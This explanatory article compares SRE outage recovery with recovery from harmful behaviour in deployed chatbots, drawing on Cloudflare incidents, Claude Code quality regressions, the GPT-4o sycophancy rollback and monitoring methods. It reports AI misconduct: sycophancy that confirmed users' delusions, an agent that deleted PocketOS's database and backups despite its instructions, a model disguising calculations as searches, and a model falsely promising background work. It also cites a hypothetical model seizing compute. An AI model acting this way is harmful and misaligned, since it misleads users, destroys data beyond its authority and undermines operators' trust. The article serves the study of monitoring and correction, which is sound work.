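# Recovery from harmful behaviour in deployed AI models: what carries over from outage response

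## What does recovery mean after an outage, and what changes when the failure is in behaviour?

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the discipline of keeping large online services, such as search engines and payment systems, running. Much of it concerns outages, periods when a service is unavailable or returns errors. In the usual routine, monitoring software detects the fault, engineers reverse the change that caused it and record how long the service was down, and afterwards they write an account of what went wrong. Companies that run AI chatbots now use parts of this routine when the service stays up and answers every request, but the answers flatter, mislead or harm people, or the model takes actions that nobody authorised. Whether the routine works there depends a good deal on what "recovery" means, because the word has several meanings that engineers rarely need to separate in an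 ordinary outage.

Site reliability engineering (SRE) began at Google in 2003, when the company put a software engineer in charge of a seven-person operations team. The *Introduction* to Google's book on SRE lists the current responsibilities of such teams, including availability, speed, monitoring, emergency response and change management. By Google's count, roughly 70% of outages are due to changes in a live system, so reversing the latest change is a good first guess at a remedy, often before anyone understands the fault.

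### An ordinary outage

On 5 December 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many of the world's websites, broke part of that network for 25 minutes. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day. Its engineers were raising a size limit to protect customers against a newly disclosed security flaw. An internal testing tool could not handle the new limit, so at 08:47 UTC the engineers switched the tool off through a system that sends settings to every server within seconds. The change exposed a bug in an older version of Cloudflare's software, and servers running that version began to return error code 500, which means that a server has failed to handle a request. The customers affected accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare serves. Automated alerts went off at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and a minute later all traffic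 was flowing normally.

Engineers decide in advance what counts as a broken service, so nobody has to debate it during an outage. They choose a service level indicator, a measured quantity such as the share of requests that succeed, and set a target for it, called a service level objective (SLO). One example in Google's *Service Level Objectives* is that 99% of a certain type of request should finish in under 100 milliseconds. Software can then monitor the service and alert a person only when there is something to do. The team also uses the target to decide when the service has recovered.

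The reversal at 09:11 was a rollback, which replaces a changed version of a system with an earlier one. A rollback needs a known-good state, meaning an earlier version that engineers have good reason to believe was free of the fault, usually because it was running without trouble a short while ago. In a longer outage on 18 November 2025, an oversized configuration file crashed the software that routes Cloudflare's traffic (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers stopped the system from producing new files, tested an old one, watched the service recover, and then sent the old file to the whole network. Cloudflare has since changed its systems to fall back automatically on the last known good configuration where possible.

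Teams often summarise their record as MTTR, mean time to recovery (the R can also stand for repair, restore or resolve). For incidents lasting d₁ to dₙ, it is the average, (d₁ + … + dₙ)/n. In its later review, Cloudflare (2025) reported that the two outages lasted about two hours and ten minutes and about 25 minutes, which would give an MTTR of about 78 minutes. Nash, in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, traces the measure to factory production lines, where the same part breaks in the same way and takes a predictable time to fix. Google's introductory chapter treats MTTR as the most relevant measure of emergency response, but Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, finds such averages poorly suited to making decisions or tracking trends.

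The last step is the postmortem, which Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines as a written record of an incident, its impact, the steps people took to end it, its root causes, and the follow-up work to keep it from happening again. Teams commonly write one after visible downtime, any data loss, a slow resolution, or a monitoring failure. Postmortems are blameless by convention, which means teams look for the conditions that made an error likely rather than for a person to punish.

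### What the routine depends on

The December outage was short because four conditions held.

The fault was visible. Servers returned an error code that a machine could count, and the alert followed the change by three minutes.

Cloudflare and its customers agreed on what counted as a working service, so once the errors stopped, neither had grounds to say it was still broken.

The earlier version was sound enough to get websites back. The bug had been in the code for many years, but the old settings never triggered it.

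Most of the harm from an outage stops when service returns. Someone who gets an error page at 9:00 can load the site at 9:15. A shop may have lost sales in between, but the error pages cause no further damage.

The agreed test is the condition that SRE's own literature treats most cautiously. Google's chapter on objectives says that correctness, meaning whether the right answer came back, matters for all systems, but that meeting it is "usually not an SRE responsibility" because it is often a property of the data rather than the infrastructure. The chapter also says that "user delight" is hard to specify as an objective. These are side remarks in a book about search engines and storage, but they cover most of what can go wrong with a chatbot.

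### How a chatbot is built

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece. The model's responses depend on its weights, which are numbers learned in training. A large model has many billions of them. Training on a large amount of text first produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. Developers first train the model on examples of good responses, written by people or by other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A reward signal may track whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, or whether users like it. How much each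 signal counts relative to the others shapes the model's final behaviour.

Several other layers surround the weights. The system prompt gives the model standing instructions before it receives the user's message. Filters screen the model's inputs and outputs. Product settings include how long the model reasons before it answers and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. An agent, a model that uses tools to act by running code, sending email or changing files, also has permissions that determine what those tools can reach.

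A fault can be in any of these layers, and the layer affects how quickly developers can fix it. They can rewrite a system prompt in an evening, but changing the weights means training further or going back to an older set. Unlike Cloudflare's switched-off tool, a new set of weights doesn't correspond to a single change. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one updated model, which can misbehave even if each adjustment looked like an improvement on its own.

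### Failures of behaviour

A behavioural failure occurs when a deployed model stays available but acts in ways that are harmful or that its developer did not intend. The model may give worse answers, as when Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, became forgetful and less capable for some users in March and April 2026. It may hold harmful conversations, as when an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. It may also take an unauthorised action. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, although the agent's instructions ruled out destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

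People in the industry have noticed the resemblance to outages. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, said OpenAI's account reminded him of a good outage postmortem, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug". But each of the three cases fails to meet a different set of the conditions that outage response relies on.

With Claude Code, the fault was hard to see and the tests for it were weak. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt that capped the length of its replies. None of them changed the model's weights. Each reached a different group of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague general decline, and Anthropic at first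 had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in feedback. The line about length had passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop. The lower reasoning default was a deliberate trade of some quality for speed rather than a malfunction, and users told Anthropic they preferred the quality. The other two conditions mostly held. Going back to the old settings worked, the discarded-reasoning bug had an ordinary fix, and the poor answers mostly stopped mattering once better ones replaced them.

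The GPT-4o update did worse. No server failed, so an error counter would not have detected the problem. OpenAI's evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but the company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or the user's own good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but such an impression is hard to weigh against favourable test results, and OpenAI launched. It later restored the previous version, although its staff had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, so that version was a less certain known-good state than an old configuration file. The harm could also continue after the rollback. If someone had quarrelled with a relative or made a rash decision after a weekend of encouragement, restoring the old model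 did not undo it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a rare effect of this kind could reach a great many people.

At PocketOS, by contrast, the fault and the test were both plain, because the database was gone and no one had asked for that. The two remaining conditions failed. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, records that the backups disappeared along with the data and that a 30-hour outage followed. Returning to an earlier version of the agent, even if one would have behaved better, could not have restored the data. The known-good state that mattered was a copy of the data, and the agent had deleted the copies within its reach. Fortunately, PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, keeps disaster backups in addition to its users'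 own. Railway restored the data, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

### Four senses of recovery

When a company announces that it has resolved an incident, it may mean any of four things.

Containment means stopping or reducing further harm, whether or not anyone knows the cause. *Anatomy of an Incident* (Sachto and Walcer, 2022) compares it to putting a bucket under a leaking roof before going up to look for the hole. During the November outage, Cloudflare's engineers routed two services around the failing software at 13:05, which reduced errors almost an hour and a half before the main repair.

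Restoration means returning the service to behaviour judged acceptable. Cloudflare restored most of its traffic at 14:30 on the same day and the last affected services at 17:06.

Correcting the cause means changing what produced the behaviour so that it does not return. The rollback of 5 December removed the trigger but left the old bug in place. Two weeks later, Cloudflare announced a plan to stop single mistakes from spreading across its whole network, and ranked it above all its other work.

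Redress means repairing harm or compensating people for it. Ordinary online services often promise it in a service level agreement, a contractual commitment that attaches a rebate or penalty to a missed target. Anthropic offered a modest form of redress when it reset usage limits for all Claude Code subscribers, because it believed the bug had also been using up their allowances faster than expected.

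In a simple outage, one action can both contain the fault and restore the service. Cloudflare's action at 09:11 did both within a minute in the December outage. Individual visitors had little to claim. Correcting the underlying problem could wait because the company froze all other changes to its network in the meantime.

After a behavioural failure, containing the problem, restoring what was lost and fixing the cause can happen separately. OpenAI contained the GPT-4o problem on a Sunday night by editing the system prompt, began the rollback on Monday, and was still working out the cause at the end of that week. Its published list of improvements covers testing, launch decisions and release notes, but includes nothing for people who had already acted on what the model told them. At PocketOS, the deletion was complete after nine seconds, so there was nothing to contain. Restoration depended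 on another company's backups, and getting the data back did not in itself change the agent or its permissions.

Failures in behaviour differ from outages in degree. Even the November outage was partly silent. Customers on Cloudflare's older software saw no errors, but the system that estimates whether a visitor is a bot gave every visitor a score of zero, so sites with rules to block bots would have turned away many real people. Some outages also have no broken part to replace. In a chapter on major outages in which no single component fails, *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) discusses a day in 2019 when searches for places in Japan mostly failed on Google Maps.

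Faults that corrupt stored data are the outages most similar to behavioural failures, because the damage remains after the fix. One engineer quoted in Nash's talk likes to keep 24 to 48 hours of incoming data in reserve, so that if the main store starts writing bad records, the team can fix the bug and then reprocess the saved data, and customers lose nothing. That works because the team still has the original input and a system that can process it correctly. Fixing a chatbot that gave bad advice does not undo what a person has already done because of it.

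## Why can a harmful behaviour go unnoticed for weeks or months?

Detection delay is the time between the start of a failure and the point when someone able to act on it recognises it. In Cloudflare's December outage it was three minutes, because the broken servers returned error codes and software was counting them. A chatbot that flatters a user, or loses track of a task halfway through, still answers without returning an error code, so every operational measure looks normal. Someone has to notice the fault in the content of the answers, which can take weeks even when users complain loudly.

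### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

Claude Code's quality began to decline on 4 March 2026, and Anthropic did not resolve the problem until 20 April, although this should have been an easy case. The faults affected the quality of the assistant's work rather than its values, and nothing suggests that it was deceiving or manipulating anyone. Programmers can usually see whether their code works, and they had good reason to report it when it didn't.

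On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model thinks before it answers. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed to freeze. Medium effort had scored slightly lower in internal tests but was much faster on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. It reversed the change on 7 April.

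The second change, on 26 March, was meant to make it cheaper to resume an old session. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept deleting that reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its current approach, and users saw repetition and odd choices of tools. The bug also stopped the system from reusing text it had already processed, and Anthropic believes this drained users' allowances. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.

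On 16 April, alongside a new model called Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to make Claude less wordy. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic removed it four days later.

The problems affected different users at different times, so two colleagues comparing notes could easily have decided that one of them was imagining it. The first change did not affect users who had set the effort level by hand, and the bug did not affect those who never left a session idle for an hour. The two overlapped from 26 March to 7 April. By Anthropic's dates, none of the three was in force between 10 and 16 April, and then quality fell again for a new reason. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* (2026) cites press coverage that some users felt "gaslit" by the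 company's first response, which implied that nothing was wrong. Anthropic had begun to investigate in early March, but the reports did not yet stand out from the usual complaints.

Anthropic's own staff did not see the problem either. Many used a version of Claude Code built for testing new features instead of the public one. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed the model's thinking and unintentionally suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

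Anthropic described the idle session as a corner case, an unusual situation that tests tend to skip. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on Anthropic's account, said he had 11 such sessions open and estimated that he spends more time typing into idle sessions than into fresh ones. He may be unusual, but the heaviest users can routinely encounter situations that testers consider rare.

Engineers did not find the 3% drop from the word limit until the investigation, when they ran a broader set of tests while removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One of those tests showed the drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of model-specific tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more of its staff use the public version.

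People outside Anthropic could measure the decline. Stella Laurenzo published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ's summary, the audit found that Claude had shifted from reading the code first towards editing it straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms closely fit the three causes.

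### An earlier case at the same company

Anthropic had a similar problem seven months earlier. In August and early September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run its models intermittently made Claude's answers worse, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The first was an error in routing requests by context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In its worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. The second, a wrong setting on some servers, corrupted the output of three models for between a few days and just over a week. The third was in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip, and it affected a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks.

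The routing bug seems to have lasted longest. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes the company's notice that a bug degraded a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, and that the impact grew from 29 August, more than three weeks after the bug began. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), in its public incident log, shows that engineers had found the causes and put remedies in place by 12 September.

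Again the symptoms differed between groups of users, and again the tests missed them. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes two reasons the company gave. The first is that Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes", so a test that scores only the finished task can give full marks to a model that made mistakes along the way. The second is that Anthropic, for privacy, restricts when its engineers may look at users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs.

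Afterwards Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, and in more places. InfoQ quotes a sceptical reader, Mike Hearn, who saw no sign of unit tests, which check one small part of a program at a time, and thought the company was just relying more on evaluations of the whole model. What happened the following April partly supports his criticism, since a change that caused a 3% drop on one test passed the evaluations Anthropic chose to run. But the bug in idle sessions also got past unit tests. The 2025 faults were in the servers and the 2026 faults were in the product built around the model, so better tests for the first kind would not necessarily have caught the second.

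### When users like the fault

Claude Code's users disliked what was happening. When a model flatters users or agrees with their false beliefs, the people best placed to report the problem may enjoy it, and so may not report it.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had AI models classify 1.5 million Claude chats from one week in December 2025, without people reading the chats. Among other things, they looked for "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs. It counted as severe if, for example, the model confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. They found severe cases in 0.076% of conversations. In some groups of chats, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that a user was under surveillance, and users came back with more and more elaborate theories for it to confirm.

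In a separate set of chats that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Users rate an answer within seconds of getting it, but may not regret acting on it until weeks later, if at all. Some did go back and tell Claude that they wished they had not sent a message it had drafted. But Sharma and colleagues treat their count of actual harm as a lower bound, partly because many people who regret acting on a chatbot's advice will never return to say so.

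The first warnings OpenAI received looked like praise. In March 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received many emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails. When OpenAI tested the April 2025 update to GPT-4o on a small group, users were more likely to return each day, so by that measure the fault looked like an improvement.

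OpenAI recognised that update as a problem within about two days of its full release. The flattery was so crude that people posted examples to make fun of it, including one in which the model said a café serving soggy cereal "has potential". Public mockery can expose a problem quickly, but only when users see that something is wrong. Someone who has become convinced over several weeks of private conversation that he has made a great discovery is unlikely to share the transcript to mock it.

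### Nobody was searching for it

In early 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators searched ChatGPT conversations for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, material showing child exploitation. They were not yet looking for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI described the tests that could block a launch as mostly concerned with harm done by a malicious user, though it also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. Looking for malicious users is a poor way to find an ordinary user whom the model is leading astray.

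OpenAI had warnings. In 2020 its staff were already arguing about lonely users of Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's technology, and Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, found that the underlying model sometimes gave disturbing advice about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. In autumn 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although that does not show which caused the other. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but by April 2025 their work was not yet part of the checks before a launch, so those checks did not measure a danger that some staff knew was possible.

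Seven months after the March emails, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people. It also estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

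These figures are prevalence, the share of people who show a condition at a given time, not counts of people whom ChatGPT harmed. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many with psychosis or mania, whether or not it contributes to either. To estimate the model's effect, researchers would need to compare its users with, for instance, similar people who don't use it, or with the same people before they started. The 0.07% also doesn't show how often the model answered badly. OpenAI estimated that its latest update had cut unsatisfactory replies to difficult mental health conversations by 65% in live use, but gave no figure for how common such replies had been. The standard for a good reply is also somewhat uncertain, since the clinicians who judged the answers agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

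Some mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the danger. They were concerned about people prone to delusional thinking, perhaps 5% to 15% of the population, who may be vulnerable to constant validation without yet showing any sign of an emergency.

### How many conversations does it take?

Rare behaviour is hard to find by reading conversations at random. Suppose a fault occurs in a proportion p of conversations, and a reviewer who never misses a case reads n of them. The chance that all n are free of the fault is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing one, the reviewer must read n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) conversations, which is close to 3/p when p is small.

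| How common the fault is | Reviews needed for a 95% chance of seeing one case |
|---|---|
| 0.07% | about 4,300 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |

How much a reviewer has to read depends on whether they sample users or messages. OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of weekly users, so a reviewer sampling users would have to read everything that 4,300 people wrote in a week. A reviewer sampling single messages, for which the estimate is 0.01%, would have to read about 30,000 of them.

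Finding one case does not settle much, because a large chatbot will always have some. A developer about to release a new version needs to know whether it makes them more common. Suppose the rate rises from p₁ = 0.10% to p₂ = 0.15%. The standard formula for the number of conversations needed from each version is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The formula gives about 78,000 conversations per version, in which the developer would expect about 78 cases from the old model and 117 from the new one. Detecting a change in common behaviour takes far fewer samples. If a coding model goes from solving 80% of its tasks to 77%, the same formula gives about 2,900 tasks per version, and fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks.

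A large company can collect 78,000 conversations quickly. Sharma and colleagues use 100 million conversations a day as an illustrative figure for a large chatbot. At that volume, a new version serving 1% of traffic would reach that number in under two hours. A small service with 2,000 conversations a day, split evenly between the old and new versions, would need 78 days to collect 78,000 for each.

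At a minute each, one person would need 2,600 hours to judge the 156,000 conversations from both versions, so companies use software to sort them, and the software makes mistakes. If 0.07% of 100,000 conversations contained the harmful behaviour, a classifier that caught 99% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 69 real cases and about 1,000 harmless conversations. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

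An increase in false alarms can also look like an increase in harmful behaviour. If a new model's writing style raises the classifier's false alarm rate from 1% to 1.05%, that adds about 50 flags per 100,000 conversations, the same number as a real rise in harmful conversations from 0.10% to 0.15%. Somebody has to check a sample of the flags by hand to tell the two apart.

### Watching a model after release

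Developers now have better ways to find harmful behaviour than reading conversations at random, such as running classifiers on live traffic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes classifiers that check Claude's inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited cyber activity, such as writing malware. Such classifiers need a category that someone has already defined, and they work best when a single exchange shows the harm. Psychological harm often can't be seen in a single exchange. OpenAI, which has been working on risks of self-harm and violence that become clear only over time, notes that the signs can be subtle and spread across many ordinary messages.

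Another approach starts from the user's reaction, so nobody has to name the fault in advance. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI models to search past conversations for places where the user's mood gets worse, and then work out whether ChatGPT caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. In one, the user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and the model wrote one that deleted whole rows of data. In another, the model kept promising to finish work in the background, which it could not do. Users apparently could not have noticed some of the faults themselves. But a search that starts with unhappy users can miss flattery, because users who are delighted by every answer show no drop in mood.

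OpenAI also tries to catch faults before release by replaying old conversations, a method described in its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). It removes the old model's reply from a real conversation, has the new model write one, and counts how often something goes wrong. OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations, after removing identifying details. For 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, although the worst errors were about ten times larger. The method would have caught a new behaviour in GPT-5.1 before release, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator and presented the sums as searches.

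OpenAI does not expect replaying old conversations with a new model to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The method usually replays only one reply at a time, so it is not well suited to detecting when a model and a user encourage each other over hundreds of messages. The conversations also come from people talking to the old model, who may behave differently with a new one.

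Privacy limits nearly all of this work. Both of OpenAI's methods use only conversations from people whose settings let the company use their data to improve its models. People who opt out may differ, perhaps most in how personal their conversations are. Anthropic says its research tool Insights reports descriptions of groups of conversations and the number in each, but never the conversations themselves. From this, engineers can see that a pattern exists, but they cannot reproduce a bug. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only one conversation at a time, so they could not follow a person from one week to the next. In the rated chats they studied, potentially distorting conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. They could not tell whether the models had changed, different people were leaving ratings, or users had come to trust AI more.

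Staged release, in which a new version goes to a small group before everyone gets it, limits exposure while the developer watches for problems. After the Claude Code complaints, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable, along with soak periods, when a change runs for a while before going further. Staged release works well for faults that appear quickly and that somebody is measuring. OpenAI tested its April update in a small trial and decided to launch it partly because of the results. A week-long trial will also miss a dependence that takes two months to form. OpenAI has said it may sometimes add an "alpha" stage for volunteers who want to give direct feedback, but these volunteers are probably not the users most likely to be taken in by the model.

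User reports take little effort to collect and can catch faults that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic said it was able to find and fix the three faults in Claude Code because people sent feedback or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. But these reports depend on someone watching the model's work. One Reddit user quoted by InfoQ, worried about Claude Code handing tasks to a cheaper model, pointed out that a person working with it directly sees a drop in quality at once. In an automated pipeline, where one program passes the model's work to the next, the drop may stay hidden until three tasks later.

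There is little agreed practice for monitoring deployed AI systems. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for the US standards agency NIST. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, that they lacked trusted standards for doing it, and that human checks were hard to scale up as products gained users. They also said they often did not know what the plan was after someone had spotted an anomaly. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

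## Does bringing back the previous model restore a safe state?

Bringing back the previous model is the obvious remedy when a new one behaves badly, but it may not remove the fault. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in April 2025, and the incident seemed to be over within a week of the new version's release. Reporting later that year showed that the restored version had a milder form of the same fault.

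### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its *Model Release Notes* presented the update as an improvement to memory and problem-solving, with "subtle changes to the way it responds". Users started complaining right away. OpenAI's staff watched the feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they had concluded that the model was not behaving as they intended. They changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began the rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

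The response was fast for a fault that no error counter could detect. The episode lasted two, four or five days, depending on which start and end points are used, and the first containment came on the day OpenAI recognised the problem. If this had been an ordinary outage, the team could have closed the incident on Tuesday, when OpenAI told users that they were back on an earlier version "with more balanced behavior".

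### The version that came back

Seven months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the earlier version OpenAI restored was the late-March update, known internally as GG. The April update was called HH. Altman had complained about both. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* quotes his post, which said that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality too "sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI restored GG anyway because it had made GPT-4o better at mathematics, science and coding, and going back any further would have lost those gains.

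GG stayed the default until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August, 100 days after the rollback. OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt, but it acknowledges in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its safety report on the newer model, that system prompts have a more limited effect than post-training. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe ChatGPT as a yes-man for some users throughout that spring and summer, with consequences that have since led to court cases.

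The system card also shows that GPT-4o was still more sycophantic than GPT-5. On a fixed set of messages that could draw out a bad response, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better, and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The comparison may favour GPT-5 somewhat, since OpenAI had used a sycophancy score to train it. But an outside audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), also found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o in the ordinary chat window, although GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The system card gives no score for HH, so it does not show how much of the problem the rollback removed.

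### What a sound rollback needs

A rollback restores a safe state if the earlier version was sound, someone can test that it was, and nothing important depends on the newer one.

GG had been in service for four weeks before HH replaced it. With ordinary software, that would be good evidence that GG was safe to restore, because a broken configuration file usually crashes something within minutes. But it is weak evidence against a fault that takes people longer than four weeks to notice. The strange emails to Altman began arriving in March, and GG only came out on 27 March, so some of them were probably about the version before it, and an even older GPT-4o might not have been safe either.

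OpenAI also couldn't check how sycophantic the restored model was, because it had no sycophancy test, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. On that Monday, it had no agreed score for HH, GG or any earlier model. In practice, the restored model was expected to be better than the previous week's.

Informal checks could not replace a sycophancy test. After the rollback, a reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether she was a god, and it replied that no evidence supported this in the literal sense. The answer was sensible, but a model that flattered half the people who asked such a question would also pass a single trial half the time. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, asked whether ChatGPT was fixed, and what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one.

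Outsiders can no longer determine whether bringing back the previous model restored a safe state for GG. OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, offers dated snapshots, which stay fixed, and moving labels, which point to the newest version. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI offered the March version of GPT-4o under a moving label and said it planned to bring the improvements to a dated model. OpenAI removed the label in February 2026 without having done so. The latest fixed snapshot of GPT-4o dates from November 2024.

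*Silent Updates* (2026) finds a similar problem with GPT-5. OpenAI's published safety scores refer to families of models rather than dated snapshots, so an auditor cannot tell which version earned them. Knowing the version can matter a good deal. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested GPT-5 through the API in early October 2025 and found the reverse of the behaviour another benchmark had recorded in mid-August, while GPT-4o's results had barely changed.

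The last requirement, that nothing important should depend on the newer version, held for HH, which had been out for only a few days. It did not hold for GG, the version before it, because OpenAI valued GG's improvements. Going back further would have lost more. For example, the January 2025 update had extended GPT-4o's knowledge from November 2023 to June 2024, so reverting past it would have restored a model that knew less about recent events.

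A setting is much easier to restore than a personality. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time at some levels and mistakenly shortened it at the Extended level too. In early February, it restored Extended to its previous setting. This took 25 days, but OpenAI already knew how the old setting behaved, and nobody had to debate whether it was safe.

### The case for going back quickly

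Even so, OpenAI was right to roll back HH as fast as it did. A rollback contains harm before anyone understands the cause. When the rollback started that Monday, the teams were still gathering to work out what had gone wrong. If they had waited for a diagnosis, hundreds of millions of people would have gone on using the worse of the two models. The decision to restore GG was also easy to revise if OpenAI later found something better.

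A few weeks later, OpenAI handled a smaller problem almost exactly as it would an outage. In June 2025 it released a new snapshot of another model, o4-mini, meant to improve the length of its responses. Less than a week later, automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags, and OpenAI reverted the change. Its short public notice gives no cause. OpenAI didn't need to know the cause to revert, because software was already counting the flags, and the same count could show whether the older snapshot was better.

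In the GPT-4o case, the weak decision came after the rollback. A team that restores a doubtful version in an emergency can test it over the following days, then accept it or look for something else. OpenAI kept working on fixes, but users had GG for more than three months before a substantially less sycophantic model replaced it.

### Between full service and shutdown

A developer that doubts the previous version has options besides restoring it or switching everything off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a range of restrictions that companies can impose if they control access to their models. The paper focuses on catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen. The last column of the table adapts its ideas to a chatbot that flatters users.

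| What the developer restricts | Examples from the framework | Possible use against flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block some users, or keep access only for approved ones | Give teenagers a stricter model |
| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Limit very long sessions |
| Capabilities and features | Shorten the context window, reset sessions, filter outputs | Switch off memory, which in some cases makes sycophancy worse |
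| Uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications | Prohibit companion and therapy apps |
| All access | Withdraw the model, power it off, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review | Withdraw both HH and GG |

The entry on withdrawal, which covers GG's situation, allows a developer to withdraw earlier versions too if it is unclear whether going back to them would solve the problem. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a model hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power. Its developer shuts it down and refuses to replace it with any earlier model until engineers have checked whether those models could do the same.

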